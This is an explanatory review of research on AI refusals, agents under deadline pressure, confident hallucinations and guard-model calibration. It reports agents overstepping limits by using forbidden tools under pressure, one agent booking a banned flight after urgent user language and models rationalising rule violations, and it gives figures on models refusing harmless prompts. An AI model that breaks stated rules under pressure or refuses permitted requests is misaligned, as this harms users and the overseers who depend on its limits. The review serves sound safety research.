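An operator can enforce a limit on the model by capping the reasoning tokens or steps it may use. A deadline that is only stated in the text sets no such limit. If an agent reads that a report is due in an hour, it can still write as many tokens as before, with the same computation for each one. Any effect must come from how the model weighs the deadline against its rules. If the model shortens its reasoning after reading about a deadline, it does so in response to the text, since nothing forces it to stop.

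Extra tokens may help a model that ran out before it noticed a problem, but they are less likely to help one that noticed the problem and answered anyway.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Reasoning models write a "thinking" text before their final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether this text improves refusals in four openly available models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and 2,885 harmless ones, and four guard models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Even with full reasoning, the models made many errors. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 26.5% and 44.9%.

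To find out when the outcome settles, the researchers sampled eight thinking texts for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then generated eight final answers from every cut text. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their disagreement is

4*q*(1 − *q*)

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Answers decided by coin flips would average 0.875, since eight flips don't always split evenly. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking, and it fell further as the texts got longer. Making the models think past their natural stopping point did not change the pattern.

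This measure shows whether answers from the same cut text agree with one another. Comparing thinking with no thinking at all tests the effect on refusals more directly. Ri and colleagues did this with 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking, GPT-OSS-20B leaned toward refusal and the other three models leaned toward compliance.

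Removing the thinking made three of the four models more likely to refuse, the opposite of what we would expect if time pressure weakened restraint. Only GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse fewer harmful prompts without its thinking, and the refusals it lost are the possible overrides.

The comparison may also change more than the amount of computation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", limits thinking by stopping it after a set number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048, without changing the model or the prompt template. It treats switching thinking off or choosing a lower effort setting as a different mode, rather than as less of the same thinking, because these also change the template or the system prompt. This is a serious concern for refusals, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts alone change how readily a model refuses.

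Thinking may matter so little because the outcome is largely determined before thinking starts. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first thinking token. It predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the final answer would be a refusal, where guessing gives 50%. The text of that token alone was nearly useless for predicting this.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) attributes a larger role to the thinking text. In four open-source reasoning models, holding that text fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused. In distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger teacher model, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine the outcome. The two studies are compatible if the model's initial state makes one outcome likely and the opening lines settle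 most of the remaining uncertainty. Few refusals would then be lost under a cap that removes only the later part of the thinking. But these results concern requests that are harmful from the outset, and an agent may not discover a conflict until many steps into its task.

### A forbidden tool and an approaching deadline

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under stated pressure, including deadlines. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so calling it differently won't help. The agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

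The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (attempts by an AI system to copy itself or extend its reach). Each scenario runs separately under each of six kinds of pressure: time, money, threats to the agent, offers of more power, shrinking resources, and hints that nobody is watching. The agent first has up to 12 turns with only the task message. It then receives up to 12 pressure messages of rising intensity, from increasingly senior senders, with up to 12 turns after each. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used it at any point.

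Every kind of pressure has five components, each rated from 0 to 10. For time pressure, they are the nearness of the deadline, the consequences of delay, the urgency of the task, changes in resources and the frequency of progress checks. On the deadline component, 0 means there is no deadline and 10 means the deadline has passed. The experiments used only levels 1 to 9, which run from a deadline more than six months away to one less than an hour away.

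The table gives results for six of the 12 models, all of which newer models have since replaced:

| Model | Used forbidden tool before any pressure message (%) | By the end, all six pressures (%) | By the end, time pressure (%) | Share of failures that came before any pressure message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 29.6 |
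| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 75.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 34.9 |

The last column shows some of the misses. About three-quarters of Qwen 3 8B's failures came before any pressure message, so pressure cannot explain them. Under 5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures came that early, so the rest could be overrides.

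How many of the later failures really are overrides is hard to say, because the messages also brought more turns. The agent had at most 12 turns before the first message and at most 156 in the whole run. Suppose that the messages had no effect, and that each of the 13 stages carried the same independent chance of failure, *p*. The chance of failing at some point would then be

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³

With GPT-4o's initial rate of 4.7%, this calculation gives 46%, almost exactly the rate Sehwag and colleagues observed. It gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the observed rate, and 25% for o3, more than twice the observed rate. Treating the turns as independent is crude, since a model that holds back once in a scenario will probably hold back there again. Still, the calculation shows that extra turns alone could produce a large increase.

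In scenarios where GPT-4o had not already failed, its failure rate, calculated from the level-by-level results, was about 4% before any message, 11% after the first, 2% after each of the second and third, and between 3% and 6% after each later one. The rise after the third message suggests that escalation had some effect, particularly since the remaining scenarios were those in which the model had resisted longest. But the largest increase followed the first message, when the deadline was over six months away, so urgency is a poor explanation for it. GPT-4o also often gave up on the task, and each new message reopened it, so this increase may partly reflect being asked again.

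The other models also tended to fail early. On average, a third of their failures came after the first two messages, when the deadline was still months away. Only 3.6% came after the last two, when less than an hour was left, although fewer scenarios were still running by then.

The scores for time pressure don't isolate the effect of the deadline either, because every pressure message in the benchmark states one, including messages about money or oversight. The average for time pressure is 46.4%, within the range for the other five pressures, 42.8% to 49.0%. In one published transcript, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives a series of messages about weak oversight while its deadline shrinks from seven weeks to 96 hours. Its written reasoning before it uses the forbidden tool includes the deadline, the low risk of detection and the blocked safe path, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Sending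 the benchmark's neutral messages over the same number of turns would provide a matched control.

PropensityBench includes one clean matched test, though it varies wording rather than time. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings. The average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain these failures, because when asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

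### When the rules leave no way to succeed

The safe tool in PropensityBench never works, so agents face a conflict between the goal and the rules from the start, whatever the deadline. Jiang and Tang (2026) study this conflict, which they call "agentic pressure", in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They trace it to three sources. Resource scarcity means too little time, money or computation to do the task properly. Environmental friction includes broken tools, missing information and rigid rules. Social inducement includes users who plead, threaten or stress urgency, as well as tempting shortcuts that the rules forbid. Time pressure can therefore come from a real limit on steps, which is a form of scarcity, or from urgent language, which is a form of inducement.

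The study used 1,000 tasks from three existing benchmarks and its own set of 50 medical scenarios. TravelPlanner asks agents to plan trips, WebArena has them work on realistic websites, and ToolBench has them call online services. Each task had a low-pressure and a high-pressure version. The main measure, safety adherence, is the share of applicable rules that the agent obeys at each step, averaged over the steps. It does not measure the share of tasks that contain a violation.

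| Model | Safety adherence, low → high pressure | Share of adherence lost | Adherence with pressure signals hidden, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 24% | — |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 28% | 0.401 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 8% | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 32% | 0.683 → 0.558 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 23% | 0.707 → 0.561 |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o also reached its goal more often, in 69.0% of tasks, up from 60.9%, as would be expected if it broke rules to reach the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its goal less often, in 58.5% of tasks, down from 66.3%.

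In these tasks a deadline can both add urgency and make it impossible to succeed within the rules. One example bans flights but includes a request that only a flight can satisfy in time. Without the deadline the traveller could take a train, so removing it would also remove the conflict. A full matched test would need four versions of each task, with and without urgent language, and with and without a way to succeed within the rules.

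Jiang and Tang describe one pair of runs that comes close to isolating urgency. An agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the user stressed urgency, the agent declared an exception and booked a flight. Without the urgent language, it explained that no permitted route existed and refused. Both runs had the same deadline and no permitted way to meet it, so the urgent language seems to have led the agent to override the rule. But this is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, and the urgent run also involved repeated retries. A second pair, from the medical scenarios, doesn't isolate urgency because the patient, the request and the stakes all change.

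Agents can break more rules even without a deadline or any mention of urgency. In a pilot study with TravelPlanner, Jiang and Tang either extended the task beyond 50 steps or added random tool errors, and both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents satisfied. This doesn't prove that the agents were trading safety for success, because they also have more chances to make mistakes in longer tasks.

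To test whether agents react to the pressure signals themselves, the researchers hid them from the part of the system that makes decisions. One call to a model condensed the user's message and the tool errors into a neutral summary, and a second call planned the next step from that summary. Under high pressure, this recovered about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lost adherence, 20% of Qwen3-32B's and 10% of GPT-4o's.

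Jiang and Tang conclude that the perception of pressure, not the complexity of the task, causes the violations. That is a fair reading of part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss but a weak one of GPT-4o's, nine-tenths of which remained. The planner still received the goal and the state of the task, so the summary may have preserved the conflict between the goal and the rules. The summary also removed emotional language and raw error messages along with urgency, so even the recovered part of the loss does not measure what the deadline contributed.

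### Whether more reasoning protects the rules

Jiang and Tang also argue that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models make better excuses. They had GPT-4o grade each agent's written reasoning from 0, for a principled refusal, to 5, for an explicit argument that the goal justifies breaking the rule. Three people graded 300 examples on the same scale, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 92.3% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had the highest rationalisation scores, 4.4 and 4.6, and the largest absolute drops in adherence. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6, and Jiang and Tang attribute its failures mainly to forgetting the rules.

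The comparison across models is weak evidence that reasoning caused the drop. The two most capable models started with the highest adherence, so theirs had further to fall. As a share of its starting level, GPT-4o's adherence fell slightly less than Qwen3-8B's, and GPT-4o still obeyed more rules under pressure than any other model. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 for rationalisation, and its adherence fell the least. In PropensityBench, a model's rank on a public leaderboard of general ability barely correlated with its use of forbidden tools (about 0.10). o3 had the lowest rate of use and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, though both reason before they answer.

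Adding deliberation to the same model is a better test. Jiang and Tang asked agents to criticise their own plans for violations before acting. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.545 to 0.529 and its rationalisation score rose from 4.6 to 4.8, while Qwen3-32B's adherence rose from 0.328 to 0.334. These changes are small, and adherence moved in opposite directions in the two models, so the results don't support the idea that reflection improves adherence or does it much harm.

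A written excuse may not cause the violation it accompanies. Ri and colleagues found points where a model's thinking switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, then generated 100 final answers from the text before each switch and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, made no significant difference to the answers. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. The switches that did have a significant effect usually moved the answers in the direction of the switch.

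An agent might likewise decide what to do before it comes up with an excuse. But the agent in the Tokyo case learned only gradually that no train would arrive in time, so it had new facts to consider as it reasoned. Ri and colleagues' prompts contained the whole request from the start, so later reasoning was less likely to change the decision.

Prompting a model to reason about safety has a clearer effect, though much of it is a general increase in caution. When Ri and colleagues inserted a short safety primer at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's thinking, compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In signal-detection terms, the model became much more inclined to refuse (its criterion fell from about 0.7 to −0.2). It also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but was still poor at it (*d*′ rose from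 about 0.3 to 0.5).

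## Confident wrong answers and the refusal to guess

A model can also refuse because it doesn't know the answer. This guards against false answers, or hallucinations, but confidence might keep the model from refusing. For example, it may recognise a name in a question and answer as though it also knew the fact being asked for. A confidence gate can still withhold that answer, but only if the model's confidence is low.

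### Refusal as the default

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which rewards plausible guesses. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, outside the usual chat format, about the sport that Michael Batkin plays, and the model completed it with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. Later training as an assistant discourages such guesses. When the team asked the same model about Batkin in a chat, it apologised instead of naming a sport.

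The "can't answer" features behind that apology are active by default because they get input from features that respond to any chat between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for known people and known answers, such as those for Michael Jordan, inhibit both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features. If this account is right, the model refuses unless features for something familiar suppress the refusal, so refusing doesn't depend on detecting that a fact is missing.

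The researchers tested this by raising or lowering the features while the model ran. When they raised the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they lowered those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The refusal also failed in one case without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's own authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.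 When the team strongly reduced these features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

That last experiment resembles a matched test, because the question stayed the same and only the signal of familiarity changed. The model refused without the signal and answered with it, so the false attribution looks like an override. But reducing the same features also made the model hesitate to name Jordan's sport, which it could normally name, so the intervention may make the model less likely to answer any question. A better test would also apply the intervention to questions about Karpathy that the model can answer, to see whether refusals increase more for the questions it can't.

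Lindsey and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. Raising the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question wasn't enough to cause a refusal, which their account did not predict. The interventions also had to be very strong relative to the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Features for known and unknown names

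Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 family of open models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

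For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

*s* = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)

Here *f* is the share of names for which the feature is active. A feature that responds to every known name and no unknown name scores 1. To find a feature that works for names in general, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown names. The resulting "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

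Next, they asked the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature to the model's internal state raised refusals to nearly 100%. Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature greatly reduced refusals, while adding the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

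The weak effect of the "known" feature matters most for confident errors. If familiarity alone easily overrode the refusal, adding that feature should have caused many more guesses. Refusal in Gemma seems to depend more on a signal that the name is unfamiliar, and a model that fails to produce this signal will guess. The researchers again used a strong intervention, adding about twice the normal magnitude of the model's internal state at that point, so the experiment shows that the features can have these effects but not how large the effects are in ordinary use.

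The "unknown" feature can also interfere with recall itself. Adding it reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. These features have less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether the model was sure it knew a given name, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and adding either feature changed this only somewhat.

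A model could also refuse when an internal signal indicates that its answer is likely to be wrong. The team looked for such a signal by comparing the models' internal states just before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's internal state evidently contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong, but the model answered anyway.

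### Recall and truth

Such warning signals may detect only one kind of error, a guess made without a learned association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and reveal little about whether the result is true. In their example, a model wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Because Obama made his political career in Chicago, the two names appear together so often in training text that a model can link them whatever the question is. This association can produce the answer just as a real memory would. A model guessing the birthplace of an unknown person has no such association to use.

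To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 unfinished factual sentences to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

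The researchers then tested how well various signals distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for three of them:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
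| Classifier trained on the last token's internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Token probability detects unassociated errors well but is no better than guessing for associated ones. A gate that used it would release associated errors about as readily as correct answers. The trained classifier does somewhat better but is still unreliable.

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but it was no more likely to refuse those that had produced associated errors (28%) than those it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such errors only to 33%.

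Part of this overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined an associated error as one that depends on the subject's name about as much as a correct answer does. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and point out that separate interventions on other parts of the model gave the same pattern. The definition may also favour confident errors, since blocking the name can change a prediction more when the prediction strongly favours one token.

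*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, stated that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states. The newer, softer claim that these states "mainly" reflect recall fits the results better, because an AUROC of 0.69 is weak but above chance.

Associated errors are most common on popular subjects, where users might least expect them. On questions about the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, LLaMA answered 5% correctly and made associated errors on 1%. On the most popular, it answered 52% correctly and made associated errors on 14%. The share of all errors that were associated errors therefore rose from about 1% to 29% from the least to the most popular subjects. The false attribution to Karpathy fits this pattern, although nobody has run the same test on it.

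### How a confidence gate sets its threshold

A confidence gate needs a number to compare with its threshold. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested three common measures. The simplest is the probability of the first token of the answer, *p*₁, ignoring openings such as "The answer is". Another is the gap between the two most probable first tokens:

gap = *p*₁ − *p*₂

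If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45 and "Lyon" 0.40, the gap between them is only 0.05. If the runner-up has a probability of 0.05 instead, the gap is 0.40, although the probability of "Paris" is the same.

Both measures can mistake a choice of wording for doubt about the answer. A model that hesitates between "JFK" and "Kennedy" isn't unsure who the president was. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing:

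SE ≈ −(1/*C*) Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *C* is the number of groups, and *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability of group *i*. If every answer has the same meaning, there is one group with a probability of 1 and the entropy is 0. With two equally likely meanings, the entropy is about 0.69. High entropy means low confidence, so a gate releases answers whose entropy is below the threshold. Because this form of the measure gives each group equal weight, a 90–10 split scores about 1.20, more than an even split, although the model favours one meaning much more strongly.

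Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes:

*T*\* = the value of *t* that minimises (wrong answers with confidence above *t* + correct answers with confidence below *t*)

The study fitted its gate to equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which makes the gate stricter. If a higher threshold would stop ten more of every 100 errors but withhold five more of every 100 correct answers, raising it is worthwhile when the numbers are equal. With 2,000 correct answers for every 100 errors, the same change would withhold 100 correct answers to stop ten errors, and would not be worthwhile. A gate fitted to the natural mix of answers would therefore let more errors through than the one in the study.

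### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a wrong answer because it learned something false. To rule out that explanation, Simhi and colleagues looked for errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

The researchers first asked each question in a plain format, after three examples. The model answered once with its most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it consistently gave the right answer. They then asked the question again after one of two introductions. In the "Child" version, a student asks for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" version, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students take a hard test that they only need to pass, and Bob, the weaker student,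 gives the answers. They counted a wrong answer here as CHOKE if the model had known the fact and its confidence was above the threshold.

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of short factual questions. The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They also tested the larger Gemma-2-27B. After the researchers removed doubtful cases, such as synonyms of the right answer, the six smaller models got between 2% and 20% of the remaining questions wrong, depending on the model, introduction and question set.

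Between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the best threshold, so a gate using that threshold would release them. This happened with all three measures, and Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. A higher threshold would stop more errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, many of which had low confidence.

The word "overriding" in the name refers to the model's knowledge, not to the gate. The plain and modified prompts form a matched pair, but the change in wording altered the answer itself. For the gate, a confident error is still a miss. The change in wording kept the model from giving an answer it had available.

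The study also leaves out many errors that a real gate would face, because it covers only questions the model can answer. In the follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), three base models failed all six attempts on about 30% of the TriviaQA questions and more than 60% of the Natural Questions set. The paper classifies these failures as gaps in knowledge and does not measure how often the models were confident in their wrong answers.

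### Neutral prompts and instruction tuning

One objection to CHOKE is that the introductions were designed to cause errors, and Alice and Bob's exam almost encourages a careless answer. *HACK* therefore used 56 prompts that were more natural, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to answer accurately. Human raters in a small study judged these prompts to be neutral. Even an instruction to be truthful could change a correct answer. When told to be "meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

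With the neutral prompts, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were above the threshold, close to the original range. The rate of such errors was also similar. In the main comparison of prompt types, the three base models given neutral prompts wrongly answered about 4% to 5% of known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 11% of those from Natural Questions.

The researchers also checked whether the models had the missing answers. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for correct and wrong answers, then added this difference while the model answered. This can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it should help only when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions but less than 8% on unknown ones. This gap supports the classification of questions as known or unknown, although most errors on known questions remained.

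Instruction tuning made the models' confidence harder to interpret. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A developer who kept the old threshold after tuning would therefore release many more errors. Choosing a new threshold for the tuned model changes the picture, as the shares of Mistral's errors above the best threshold show:

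| Confidence measure | TriviaQA, base → tuned (%) | Natural Questions, base → tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 → 22.4 | 39.6 → 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1 → 21.8 | 42.1 → 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 → 22.8 | 20.0 → 31.2 |

The tuned model still did worse in four of the six comparisons, but on Natural Questions the two simpler measures released a smaller share of its errors. Tuning clearly inflated the probabilities, but it did not always make wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

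These models are all small by current standards and date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer commercial systems. The questions also have short answers and come without documents to consult. A gate for long answers would need a way to select which claims to measure, and the probability of the first token would help little.

### Noise and mislabelled answers

Some confident errors might be accidents, in which a small change in wording pushed both the answer and its probability the wrong way. If so, different introductions should produce different confident errors. In the original study, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors from the Child and Alice-Bob versions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. With first-token probability as the measure of confidence, the confident errors had a similarity of 18% to 36%,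 depending on the model and question set. Random sets of the same number of errors had a similarity of 3% to 13%.

This rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show that confident errors are a special kind of error. If the model's confidence on a question stays similar from one prompt to the next, any group of errors selected by confidence will tend to recur. The researchers also tested the least confident errors, which recurred more often than random sets in nearly every case. For Llama on TriviaQA, the similarity was 18% for the least confident errors and 27% for the most confident. This difference was 3 to 10 percentage points across the base models and 9 to 22 points across the tuned models, so the case for a distinct kind of error is stronger in the tuned models.

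Mislabelling is a more serious concern, because a model should be confident in a right answer even if it has been marked wrong. At least two of the study's six examples of confident errors look correct. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, but the expected answer was "biodiversity". The tuned Gemma named Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the expected answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Other examples are plainly wrong, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book.

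*HACK* reports a manual check of 40 supposed errors, one of which (2.5%) was essentially correct. This could matter if such cases are concentrated among the confident answers. If 20% of supposed errors are above the confidence threshold and all the mislabelled ones are among them, an eighth of the confident errors are not errors. At 9%, the low end of the range, the share would be more than a quarter. These rough figures from a small sample suggest that mislabelling may inflate the estimates but is unlikely to account for them entirely.

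### Why an available answer loses

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined how a model can represent a correct answer internally but fail to produce it. They studied eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the work on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. For each wrong answer, they tested whether the first token of the right answer could be decoded from the model's middle layers. They used three decoding methods and required the right token to stand out from other answers to the same type of question. In a substantial fraction of failures, the right token stood out in this way, but the model produced a different one.

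The choice depends on a margin between scores:

*M* = *z*(correct token) − *z*(strongest alternative)

*z* is the score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. When *M* is negative, the alternative has the higher score. Part of the margin comes from the specific question and part from a general preference for some tokens, which is related to how common they are, so a common wrong answer can start with an advantage. But removing the component linked to frequency rarely restored the correct answer, so this advantage can't be the main explanation.

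A confidence gate measures how far the leading token is ahead of the next one, but this gap doesn't show which token is correct. A strong wrong association and weak support for the right answer together produce the same large gap as a well-remembered fact.

Ruscio and Thompson also raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most models, this made it the first choice in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A right first token can still lead to a wrong answer, as when "John" is followed by the wrong surname. Decoding the first token is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than the six correct answers that Simhi and colleagues required. The researchers also report correcting an error in an earlier version of their work that had distorted several numbers and one conclusion.

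### Looking past confidence

If confidence can't identify these errors, a filter might use other information from inside the model. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared confidence gates, prompts that ask the model to reflect, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states. Their CM-Score is the share of confident errors that a method stops on questions whose answers the model knows. Prompting scored lowest, confidence gates somewhat higher, and probes highest. Adding additional confident errors to a probe's training data improved on the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

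Confidence gates were almost certain to score low, because the test consists of errors that confidence measures had already rated as confident. The success of the probes is more informative. A difference in the errors tested may explain why Cheang and colleagues got weak results from similar classifiers. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer, so its internal state might contain traces of the correct answer that compete with the wrong one. For many of the associated errors in the other study, the model's internal state may have contained no correct answer.

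A probe also has to suit the model it monitors. Two models that both knew the answers to a set of questions mostly got different ones wrong, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16 between their errors. Probes trained on a general set of errors were less effective than probes trained on the model's own errors. A developer would therefore need to collect new errors and retrain the probe for each model.

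## Filters that are confident and wrong

A guard model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict, which is separate from the confidence of the model whose answers it checks. With two possible labels, a guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.03 passes the text with a confidence of 0.97. To save time and money, operators often run a fast filter on everything, accept its verdict when its confidence is high, and send the remaining cases to a slower check or a person. Like a confidence gate on answers, this arrangement does not catch errors made with high confidence.

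### Measuring misplaced confidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A filter scores zero if its confidence matches its accuracy in every bin. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the overconfident error rate, the share of all cases that a guard judges wrongly with confidence above 90%.

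Suppose a filter gives 1,000 verdicts. For 900 of them, its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90. For the other 100, its confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.50. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055, which is low for a guard model. Yet 90 of the filter's 140 errors are overconfident, and these make up 9% of all verdicts. If the operator sends every verdict with confidence below 0.9 to a slower check, that check covers only the other 50 errors. Even if it corrected all of them, accuracy would rise only from 86% to 91%.

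Calibration alone would not remove these errors. Rescaling the two confidence levels to 0.90 and 0.50 would bring the calibration error to zero, but the filter would still make the same 140 mistakes. On a service where 1% of answers are harmful, a filter that labeled every answer "safe" with 99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and catch none of the harmful ones.

### The best-calibrated moderator missed the most

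Real moderators can come close to this. In Hu's Safety-Flag tests, the six general-purpose models decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 requests, posts and model answers. Hu measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave to flagging and not flagging, and also asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

The table uses the option probabilities. The last column, calculated from Hu's error rates, gives the share of a model's errors that fall in the more confident half of its verdicts. That share would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to errors.

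| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items | Error rate, all verdicts (%) | Error rate, more confident half (%) | Share of errors in that half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 16 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 32.2 | 24.7 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 24 |
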